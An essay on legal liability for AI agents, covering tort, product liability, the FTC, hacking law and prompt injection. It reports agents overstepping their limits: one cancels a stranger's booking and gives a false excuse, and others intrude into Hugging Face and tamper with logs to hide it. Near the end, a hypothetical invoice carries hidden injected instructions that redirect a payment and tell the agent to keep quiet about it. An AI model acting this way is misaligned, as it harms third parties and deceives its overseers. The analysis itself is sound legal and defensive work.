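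Employers are generally not liable when an employee goes off "on a frolic of their own", as Mallesons puts it, for example by borrowing the company van for a weekend trip. They usually are liable when the employee does the assigned job in a forbidden or foolish way. If Andrew had employed a human assistant who cancelled a stranger's reservation to move him up the waitlist, the cancellation would probably have been within the scope of the job, but reading other members' files out of curiosity probably would not. To apply this test to an AI agent, a court would need the user's instructions and enough of the log to connect the harmful step to them.

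The claim against the real Andrew would fail much sooner, because his agent was not an employee. In a 2024 case against a Catholic diocese, Australia's High Court refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employment.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong that someone else committed, but software can't commit a legal wrong because it owes nobody a duty of care. This leaves no wrong for its user to be vicariously liable for. Dogs can't commit legal wrongs either, and many legal systems deal with this by making the owner directly liable for a bite.

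### Judging the agent's conduct

In their 2024 article *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging an AI program's behaviour by an objective standard, as courts already do when they ask how a reasonable person would have acted. For wrongs that require an intention, the law could presume that the program intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the program, rather than the program itself, would be responsible for meeting the standard.

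In the gym case, a court could ask whether a reasonable assistant would have cancelled the reservation, and a reasonable assistant plainly would not have. The stranger's loss of their place was also foreseeable, so the court could presume an intention to remove them without deciding what, if anything, the model intended. The agent's explanation that it was only running a test is unreliable and would matter much less than what it did.

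Other scholars start from the agent's legal position. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, O'Keefe and several co-authors suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. An agent that breached a duty would then have committed the wrong that is otherwise missing. Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an algorithm like an employee if a company has substantial control over it and substantially benefits from it. That would cover many business agents, but "employee" would be an odd description of free software that someone runs at home.

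All these proposals need a standard of comparison. If courts compare an agent with a careful human, users may have to pay for mistakes that no human would make and that the users could not have prevented. If courts compare it with other agents, the standard will keep rising as models improve. OpenClaw's creator claims that the newest models would usually refuse to do what Andrew's agent did, which might then count against Andrew for using an older one. The human standard seems better for acts that people already understand, such as cancelling someone else's booking. A court can apply it using the agent's log, without an expert survey of the AI market.

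Herbosch doubts that tort law needs a major overhaul. He argues that scholars often treat AI as more exceptional than it is, and that its distinctive problems arise mainly with very complex systems and with systems that benefit people other than those who pay for them. The gym case partly supports him. The stranger's main obstacles are that the loss is minor and of a kind that negligence law doesn't usually compensate, and both would exist if Andrew had used a careless friend. But Herbosch's approach leaves the gap in vicarious liability. A business that replaces an employee with an agent may not have to pay for some mistakes that it would have had to pay for if the employee had made them.

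### When a company's software gives false information

Two decisions have closed part of that gap by treating what software tells the public as the company's own statement. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of his ticket being issued. A page linked from the chatbot's answer said that the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

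Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The tribunal disagreed. It considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. Because the airline was liable for its own negligence, the tribunal didn't need to decide whether a chatbot could commit a wrong.

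Schneier describes the case as a potential precedent for a duty of care. It is a persuasive example, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt also had an advantage over the gym member, because courts compensate some purely financial losses when a person reasonably relies on a careless statement, and the gym member did not rely on one.

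In May 2026 a regional court in Munich found Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. For some searches that included the word "scam", the summaries described a publishing house and its subsidiary as "known for dubious business practices" (TCI Law, *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*). Earlier German decisions had protected search engines when they merely listed other people's statements, but the court held that this protection didn't apply because the summaries were Google's own content (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

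Google could have compared the summaries with their sources. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers complained in February by lawyer's letter, email and online form, and that Google still failed to check. The complaints are useful evidence of what Google knew before the lawsuit. The court rejected the argument that users could verify the summaries themselves.

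The Munich decision is an interim injunction that ordered Google to stop repeating the claims but did not award damages. Google said it would appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

Both decisions concern companies that deployed their own AI systems to the public. They give little guidance on a private user whose agent harms a stranger, and neither involved an agent that took an action such as cancelling a booking. Schneier would apply the principle to any person or organisation that deploys an agent. He argues mainly that companies should not escape liability by replacing writers, lawyers or doctors with AI. This is convincing for companies, but Andrew wasn't replacing an employee, so a court would need another reason to make him pay for an act he didn't carelessly allow.

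### Product liability

An injured person may prefer to sue the company that made the agent, because the company is likely to have more money than the user and more control over how the agent behaves. Product liability usually requires proof of a defect. In the United States, an item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a crack, and the maker is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. A design defect affects every item, and many courts require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

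AI models don't fit these categories neatly. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make it easier to hold a developer liable without proving carelessness. But unlike a crack in one bottle, this flaw is in every copy of the model. An injured person would also have to connect one harmful action to the training data, which only the developer may be able to examine. It may be easier to show that a simple design change, such as having the agent ask before cancelling anything, would have prevented the harm.

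American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. Australian consumer law expressly includes software among the goods it covers, but its product liability rules compensate injury and certain damage to property, not the loss of a place on a waitlist. The stranger would also have to show that OpenClaw's creator supplied it in trade or commerce, even though it is free. The claim would probably fail on both points.

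### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring claims against software companies. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that the directive covers AI and other software and makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. An agent bought in November 2026 would normally remain under the old rules, although a substantial later modification could bring it under the new ones.

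The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. If an agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. Only individuals can claim, so PocketOS, as a company, could not have claimed for its rental records. The directive also doesn't cover financial loss alone, so it wouldn't help someone in the gym member's position.

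Suppose that two friends share an online folder of photographs. One of them asks a commercial AI agent to tidy up some documents, and it deletes the other's photographs. The owner wants compensation from the company that made the agent but has no access to its logs. The directive's rules on evidence would help in several ways:

- **Disclosure:** If the owner presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
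- **Presumption of a defect:** The court must presume that the agent was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence. It must also do so if the owner shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.
- **Presumption of causation:** Once the owner has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the loss if the loss is typical of that defect.
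- **Complex products:** Technical complexity may make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The owner then needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must presume it.

The company can rebut each presumption, for example by producing a log in which the user told the agent to delete the whole folder. This gives makers a good reason to keep detailed records, although the directive doesn't specify what they must log. The disclosure order applies only to the defendant, so the owner would need another legal power to obtain the friend's messages to the agent, which may be on the friend's computer.

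Makers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may limit this defence. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect volunteers who work on projects like OpenClaw. A company that builds the same software into a commercial product can still be liable.

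All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but progress has been slow. About a year before the deadline, CMS's *Transposition Time* found that the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany were ahead of the rest. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that only about a third of member states had published draft bills, which still had to be passed. Some governments are therefore likely to miss the deadline.

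A delay matters to injured people because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country has put it into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't always create the new presumptions that way. An injured person might then have a claim against the government for failing to act in time, but that is a slow way to recover a small loss, such as the value of deleted photographs.

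### The FTC's position

A regulator can demand records that an injured stranger would struggle to obtain. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Private individuals can't sue under that ban, but the FTC can investigate on its own initiative.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, discussed AI agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that he compared an agent to a tool, arguing that nobody asks what should happen to a tool when it does what someone told it to do. Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability, and he wanted to try existing consumer-protection and product liability law before asking for new powers. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their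 Actions* (2026) summarised his position as a warning that businesses remain responsible for the tasks they give to agents.

Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that the possibility of misuse did not justify penalising the developer of a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) takes this as a sign that the agency won't broadly restrict AI tools just because someone could misuse them.

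The two positions are compatible. In Rytr, Ferguson addressed what customers might do with a tool, and in 2026 he addressed what a company's own agents had done. Neither settles what the maker owes when a customer's agent does something harmful that the customer never requested.

News of an FTC investigation into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, emerged on 30 September, five days after Ferguson's remarks. The FTC had already begun the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents.

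In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that each demand was 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These are requests for evidence, not findings that either company broke the law.

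Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan argues that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. The FTC has not made such a rule, and a comment at an event is weak evidence for one. But a company without these logs would have trouble answering a 50-page demand for documents.

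### Strict liability or negligence?

Legislators could go further and make the people behind AI agents strictly liable, so that they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 bookings a month and harm a stranger once in every 10,000 bookings, at an average cost of $500. Under strict liability, the company would pay $5,000 a month for the ten incidents. A confirmation step would cost it $3,000 a month and prevent eight of them, which would reduce those payments by $4,000.

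In negligence cases, American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would be expected to prevent, which is the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Here the step costs $3,000 and prevents $4,000 of harm, so a careful company would add it. Even with the step, two strangers a month would lose $500 each. Under negligence they would receive nothing, because the company had been careful. Under strict liability the company would pay them $1,000 in total. It would still add the step, since $3,000 plus $1,000 is less than the $5,000 it would otherwise owe.

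The best argument for strict liability is that the company knows much more than the court. Suppose spending another $600 a month would prevent the remaining two incidents, which cost strangers $500 each. Under negligence, the company might not look for this improvement, because an injured stranger is unlikely to discover it and prove that the company should have made it. Under strict liability, the company would save $400 by finding it. The strangers would also no longer need test results and cost estimates to prove carelessness. And they never chose to use the agent, while the company makes money from it.

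The best argument for negligence is that a company may not receive all the benefits its agents create. For example, an agent might find dangerous errors in public medical information and prevent $10,000 of harm to strangers for every $1,000 it causes. If the company has to pay for all the harm the agent causes but can't charge those strangers for the benefit, it may withdraw a useful product. Herbosch identifies benefits to outsiders as one of the few features that distinguish some AI systems. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

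Strict liability makes the most sense for businesses that run agents at scale, because they can insure against losses, spread the cost across their customers and improve the software. Lior thinks leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share. The case is weaker for private users, because they can't redesign a model and a single accident could cost more than they own. But a user who ignores warnings or asks for a result that no legitimate method can produce should still be liable for negligence.

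A less drastic reform would presume that a deployer was careless unless it could produce records showing that it took reasonable care. Cheong and colleagues' suggestion of shifting the burden of proof could work this way. It would help a stranger who lacks evidence, without making careful deployers pay for every accident. The reform would depend on deployers keeping those records. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a US bill described by The Regulatory Review, would require consumer-facing agents to keep records of their actions and to operate under documented permission that the user can withdraw.

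## Hacking and criminal law, where intention matters

Strict liability can make a company pay for harm that nobody intended, but most serious crimes require proof of a person's state of mind. If a traveller takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel, security video can show who took it, but whether she stole it depends on whether she thought it was hers. A person who gives an AI agent a task may not have thought about the act the agent carries out. The law and policy site Just Security explains that criminal law has traditionally held a technology's operator responsible, and that generative AI strains this approach because it can seem to act independently.

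### The elements of a hacking offence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, is the main US federal law against hacking. It creates several crimes and lets some victims sue. Suppose that a bookkeeper leaves a company and later uses an old password to read its payroll files. Under the Act's broadest offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. She accessed a computer, meaning that she entered the system.
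2. She did so intentionally. Reaching the files by clicking the wrong link would not be enough.
3. She had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation she had. Here, her permission ended with her job.
4. She obtained information, which includes just reading it.
5. The computer was a "protected computer", a term that covers practically any computer connected to the internet.

If the company sued her instead, it would usually also have to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, such as the cost of investigating the break-in.

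The company's server logs could prove most of this, but authorisation depends on the rules of the system. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he could enter that part of the system and his reasons for doing so did not matter. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can close off part of a system or whether only a technical barrier can.

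Logs are weakest as evidence of intention. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department policy, which says prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. The bookkeeper knew that she had left her job, but a user whose agent found an old password and tried it might not know that the password existed.

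### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals decision on how the CFAA applies to AI agents came from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can search Amazon's shop and buy things through the user's account. As the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its shop. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. Amazon then tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini. In November 2025 it sued under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

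The case came to depend on which computer communicated with which. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant clicks the button, and the user's browser sends the next request to Amazon.

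On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued. She found that users had given the Assistant permission to enter their accounts but Amazon had not. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a rival social network kept using Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court in that case held that the rival needed permission from both the members and Facebook.

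Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without making Apple the shopper. At the hearing in June, one judge worried about "unintended consequences" if the court upheld the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

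On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read that word to mean a person or an organisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Assistant therefore could not be the one that accessed Amazon. Perplexity had not accessed it either, because its servers never communicated with Amazon's. The user had therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

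The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil case like this one, because the same words define both the civil claim and the crime. If Perplexity had broken the law by entering Amazon's site, its customers might have committed a crime by helping it, and the court doubted that Congress had wanted to criminalise ordinary shoppers. The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

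### Why it mattered where the software ran

The Ninth Circuit did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It explained that the judges in that case had assumed the rival network accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission. The rival's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook, while everything the Assistant did on Amazon passed through the user's browser.

This distinction may not last. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that companies increasingly run agents on their own servers. ChatGPT's agent, for example, runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI provides. If two people order the same brand of coffee, one through Comet and the other through an agent like ChatGPT's, Amazon receives the first order from the customer's computer and the second from the AI company's. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit closely might find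 that the AI company had accessed Amazon in the second case, even though both customers wanted the same thing and neither could tell the difference.

Wu would ask instead whose errand the agent was running. An agent that buys the coffee would have the same right to enter Amazon's site as its user. If the AI company used the session to copy Amazon's prices for its own project, the company would need its own permission. This is a better test than the location of a server, although Amazon can't see the user's instructions and might have to sue to get them. The test works less well when an agent runs the user's errand by a method the user had no right to use, such as cancelling a stranger's gym booking to get the user a place. Under Wu's rule, the AI company would have only the user's rights, which didn't include cancelling strangers' bookings, but a court would still have to decide who intended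 the cancellation.

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Chesney's court. The law firm Cooley stresses in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that the appeal decided only who was likely to win on the evidence so far. The result could be different if the AI company had more control or its servers contacted the website directly. The Ninth Circuit also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against its users, and it did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in contract or tort.

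A lawsuit with very different facts followed on 29 September. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), an advocacy group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face intrusion, under the same state law that Amazon had used. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

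OpenAI would have trouble using Perplexity's defence. No customer had asked its agents to do anything, and the agents did not reach Hugging Face through a customer's browser. If the agents were tools, OpenAI was the one using them. But the California law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer or causes access to it, so the court may have to decide what OpenAI knew.

### If the access belongs to the user

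If the user is the one who accesses a website, any unlawful access may also be the user's. In his comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users under the hacking laws.

Ordinary shoppers probably face little risk of liability under hacking law. Their valid accounts give them access to Amazon's store, so under *Van Buren* a rule against using an AI agent looks more like a limit on how they may shop than a bar on access. Amazon can close their accounts if they break its terms, but Wu notes that nothing in the court record suggests it has closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

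The harder case is an agent that goes somewhere its user could not. Suppose that a shop owner asks an agent to find out what a competitor charges its wholesale customers. The owner expects it to read public price lists. Instead, the agent guesses the password to a private one. If it works through the owner's browser, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning leads to this result:

- The agent commits no crime because it is not a person.
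- The AI company has not accessed the competitor's system because only the owner's browser contacted it.
- The owner has accessed the system without authorisation, but not intentionally.

The competitor may therefore be able to prove a break-in, and know whose agent carried it out, without being able to show that anyone committed the offence. In the Amazon case, Perplexity argued that any intention behind the Assistant's actions also belonged to the user. That argument makes sense for a purchase the user asked for, but much less for the password, because the shop owner had no such intention.

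### Ohm's testimony

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described this gap to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said that if you took any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI that summer and replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", it would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's substitution works because an employee has intentions of their own. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job at least partly for the company's benefit. If OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face to do well on a test their employer had set, a prosecutor could use what they knew and wanted as evidence against them and the company. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told the same hearing that the agents spent days hiding what they had done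 and tried to interfere with logs. Prosecutors often use a cover-up to show that a defendant knew the act was wrong. Here the cover-up would be evidence about software, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the intrusion at the time.

Ohm told the subcommittee that criminal statutes depending on human intent fit autonomous systems badly. He thought OpenAI could still be liable under existing law, since negligence, product liability and consumer-protection claims might all succeed, but he expected a lot of confusing case law and said clearer legislation would be better. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. These proposals mostly avoid the problem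 of intention by moving the dispute into civil law, where intention matters less.

Former and current officials also seem doubtful about prosecution. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present wording. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press report.

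### The gym booking as a criminal case

The gym was in Melbourne, so Australian law would apply to Andrew. Australia's federal Criminal Code contains an offence of causing unauthorised access to restricted data, or changing it without authority. The person must intend the access or change and know that it is unauthorised. As under the American law, the result would depend heavily on what Andrew knew at each stage:

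| Stage | What Andrew knew | Evidence of intention |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels the reservation before he asks about the waitlist | It could use his gym account | Almost none |
| He asks whether it can move him to the top, and it then cancels the reservation | He wanted to get ahead of three other people | Weak, because he may have hoped for a legitimate method |
| He tells it to undo the change | It could alter other members' reservations | Strong, but he was trying to repair the harm |
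| Invented: he tells it to remove the next two people as well | The method worked and the gym would object | Very strong |

If the agent had already told him about the flaw in the booking dates, the second row would look somewhat worse for him, but knowing about the flaw is not the same as knowing that the agent would remove a stranger.

The third row is awkward for the law because Andrew's request to put the stranger back was the first time he clearly asked the agent to act on someone else's reservation. On a literal reading, his attempt to help is therefore better evidence of intention than the cancellation that did the harm. He could reply that he expected the gym to welcome the correction and so did not know it was unauthorised. No sensible prosecutor would charge him for it, but the example shows that investigators can learn little about guilt from a log of actions unless they also ask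 why the user gave each instruction.

Even in the invented case, proof of intention would not guarantee a conviction, because the prosecutor would still have to prove the rest of the offence. The Australian offence applies to "restricted" data, meaning data protected by an access control system. A defence lawyer could argue that the data was not restricted because the booking system did not check who was cancelling. The prosecutor could reply that members had to log in, and that the login was an access control system.

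### Filling the gap

Lawyers have suggested several ways to hold someone criminally responsible for an act that nobody specifically intended. One is recklessness, which in American criminal law usually means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and taking it anyway. If Andrew had kept the same agent connected to the gym after it removed the stranger, without requiring it to ask first, he might have been reckless about the next cancellation.

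The CFAA already punishes people who recklessly damage a computer or its data, but only if they accessed it intentionally, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out in *AI Gone Rogue*. It therefore covers a hacker who breaks in on purpose and recklessly crashes the system, but not a user whose agent breaks in unexpectedly. Congress could extend the law to reckless access, but this might discourage safety testing, because a company that tests its agents thoroughly learns about more of their dangers and would find it harder to claim that it was unaware of a risk.

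The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this by treating people who avoid learning the truth as though they knew it. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, applies the Supreme Court's test from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) to AI hacking. The test requires that the defendant believed a fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A user who suspects an agent is using stolen passwords and turns off its log to avoid finding out could meet this test.

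Most users who don't know what their agents are doing would not meet this test. They don't read the log because it is long and they assume that nothing is wrong, which may be careless but isn't deliberate. It is also unclear how the test applies to an agent's future actions. A courier who suspects that a sealed package contains drugs could open it to check, but nobody can check in advance what an agent will do next week.

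Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that repeated incidents could establish the missing knowledge. In Kajunju's view, the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know they were capable of it, but after several such incidents nobody can. This is a good argument for recklessness or negligence, but it goes too far as proof of knowledge. A large delivery company knows that some of its drivers will speed this year, but that doesn't mean it knows about, or intends, any particular driver's speeding.

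The doctrine of innocent agency deals with people who use someone else to commit a crime. If a man falsely tells a child that a bicycle is his and asks her to fetch it, he is guilty of the theft and she is not. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. A user who tells an AI agent to break into a competitor's system could not escape liability by arguing that the software carried out the break-in.

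However, innocent agency applies only when the person behind the act has a guilty mind and the one who carries it out does not. In the shop owner's case, nobody has a guilty mind. The doctrine also adds little if courts treat agents as tools, because a burglar who uses a crowbar is already guilty under the ordinary law of burglary.

The remaining option is a new offence of carelessly deploying a dangerous agent. In the Associated Press report, Jack Nelson, a software company's security chief and deputy general counsel, compared AI companies to a tiger's owner. An owner who leaves the cage unlocked doesn't intend the tiger to hurt anyone but knows that it could. The crime would be the careless deployment itself, so the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove what anyone thought about the particular attack.

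Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes the conditions for liability. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack.

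The developer's standard is much broader than it looks. Any leading AI company knows that its models can hack, because it tests them for that ability and publishes the results. Almost all of these companies would therefore meet the second condition, and a criminal conviction could depend entirely on whether a jury thought the safeguards were reasonable, which experts don't yet agree on how to define. "Should have known" is also a negligence standard, and many lawyers object to imprisoning people for mistakes they didn't know they were making. Bailey raised a different concern, that laws like the CFAA are supposed to apply equally to all technologies.

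A narrower offence would be easier to defend. It could apply to a business that knows its agent has already entered someone else's system, has a practical way to prevent a repeat, and runs the agent again without taking that precaution. Prosecutors could prove each of these elements with incident reports and configuration files. The first victim would have only a civil claim, but convicting people for intrusions they did not expect would punish many who had done nothing blameworthy.

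### Asking for the result without ordering the lie

All these doctrines rest on the assumption that a user who never ordered a wrongful act probably didn't intend it, but experiments on dishonesty suggest that this isn't always safe. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

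Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a program do it, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it:

- **Rules:** The participant chose which number the program would report for each possible roll.
- **Examples:** The participant chose what data to train the program on, which came from people who had reported honestly, cheated partly or cheated as much as possible.
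- **A goal:** The participant set a dial somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules and 12% to 16% of those who set a goal. Cheating increased whether participants had to use the program or could choose to.

To cheat using rules, a person had to tell the program, for example, to report a two as a six. With the dial, they could turn it towards profit without specifying which false numbers the program should report. The researchers argue that people find cheating easier when they don't have to state the lie explicitly.

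In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. They didn't always ask the model to cheat more often than they asked the person. But the models were far more likely than people to obey instructions to cheat completely, and warnings against cheating usually reduced the models' compliance without eliminating it. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a human assistant may refuse a dishonest request, and delegating to software can remove that safeguard.

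The lack of an explicit order is weak evidence of innocence, because some people who give an agent a vague goal may be hoping it will do something they would rather not ask for. An investigator should therefore look at the wording of the instruction and also at what the user expected, what they had seen the agent do before and how they reacted to the result.

The experiments can't show that a particular user had this hope. They measured how often groups of people cheated for small sums, with no identifiable victim. Some participants may have turned the dial towards profit without realising that the program would lie, and the dial setting alone can't distinguish them from those who knew. A criminal court has to make that distinction beyond reasonable doubt. The participants were also shown a choice between accuracy and profit, while someone who asks an agent for a gym place may never think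 about the other people on the waitlist.

Andrew's question about getting to the top of the waitlist resembles the dial, because he named a result and left the method to the agent. The question on its own doesn't show whether he didn't care how he got the place or assumed that the agent would follow the gym's rules. His reaction is better evidence, because he told the agent to undo the cancellation as soon as he learned of it, and someone who had been hoping for that result would have been less likely to do so.

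## Hijacked agents, shared control and losses nobody can pay

Andrew had at least asked about the result his agent delivered. In other cases, a stranger redirects the agent, another company influences its choices, or the person responsible has no money. An investigator can then trace the agent's actions to a user and still not know who should pay.

### A stranger's instructions

Prompt injection is the use of planted text to make an agent follow a stranger's instructions. It works because a language model reads the user's request and the page or email as one stream of text, and can mistake part of the page or email for a request. Anthropic gives the example of an agent asked to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send out the company's recent internal communications.

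In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an agent to pay the month's invoices. A stranger has sent one that looks like a regular supplier's. The stranger has used white text on a white background to claim that the supplier has changed banks, give a new account number and tell the agent not to mention the change. The agent pays $4,000 into the stranger's account and reports that it has paid every invoice.

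The firm's records would contain:

- **Bank record:** a payment made with the firm's own login, within its usual limits.
- **Delegation credential:** the firm's signed permission for this agent to pay invoices of up to $5,000.
- **Model provider's record:** a series of calls from the firm's account.
- **Agent's log:** the bookkeeper's instruction, followed by the payment.

All of these are accurate and lead to the firm. The stranger left traces only in the hidden text and the details of the receiving account. If the software didn't save a copy of the invoice, the payment will look like an ordinary mistake by the agent or the bookkeeper.

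Computer scientists knew about this kind of problem long before AI agents. In a 1988 article, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it worked for both the company and the user and had no way to distinguish whose permission it was using.

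The invoice agent is a confused deputy too. It has the firm's permission to make payments, and it uses that permission for someone who has none. Hardy's solution was to make anyone who names a file also supply the permission to use it. That is hard to copy here, because the stranger's request arrives as ordinary text and the agent treats it as part of the firm's task. The intersection rule for delegation chains wouldn't stop the payment either, because a $4,000 invoice is within everyone's limits. A simpler and better check would be for ordinary software to refuse to pay any account that isn't on the firm's list of approved suppliers.

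### How often the attacks succeed

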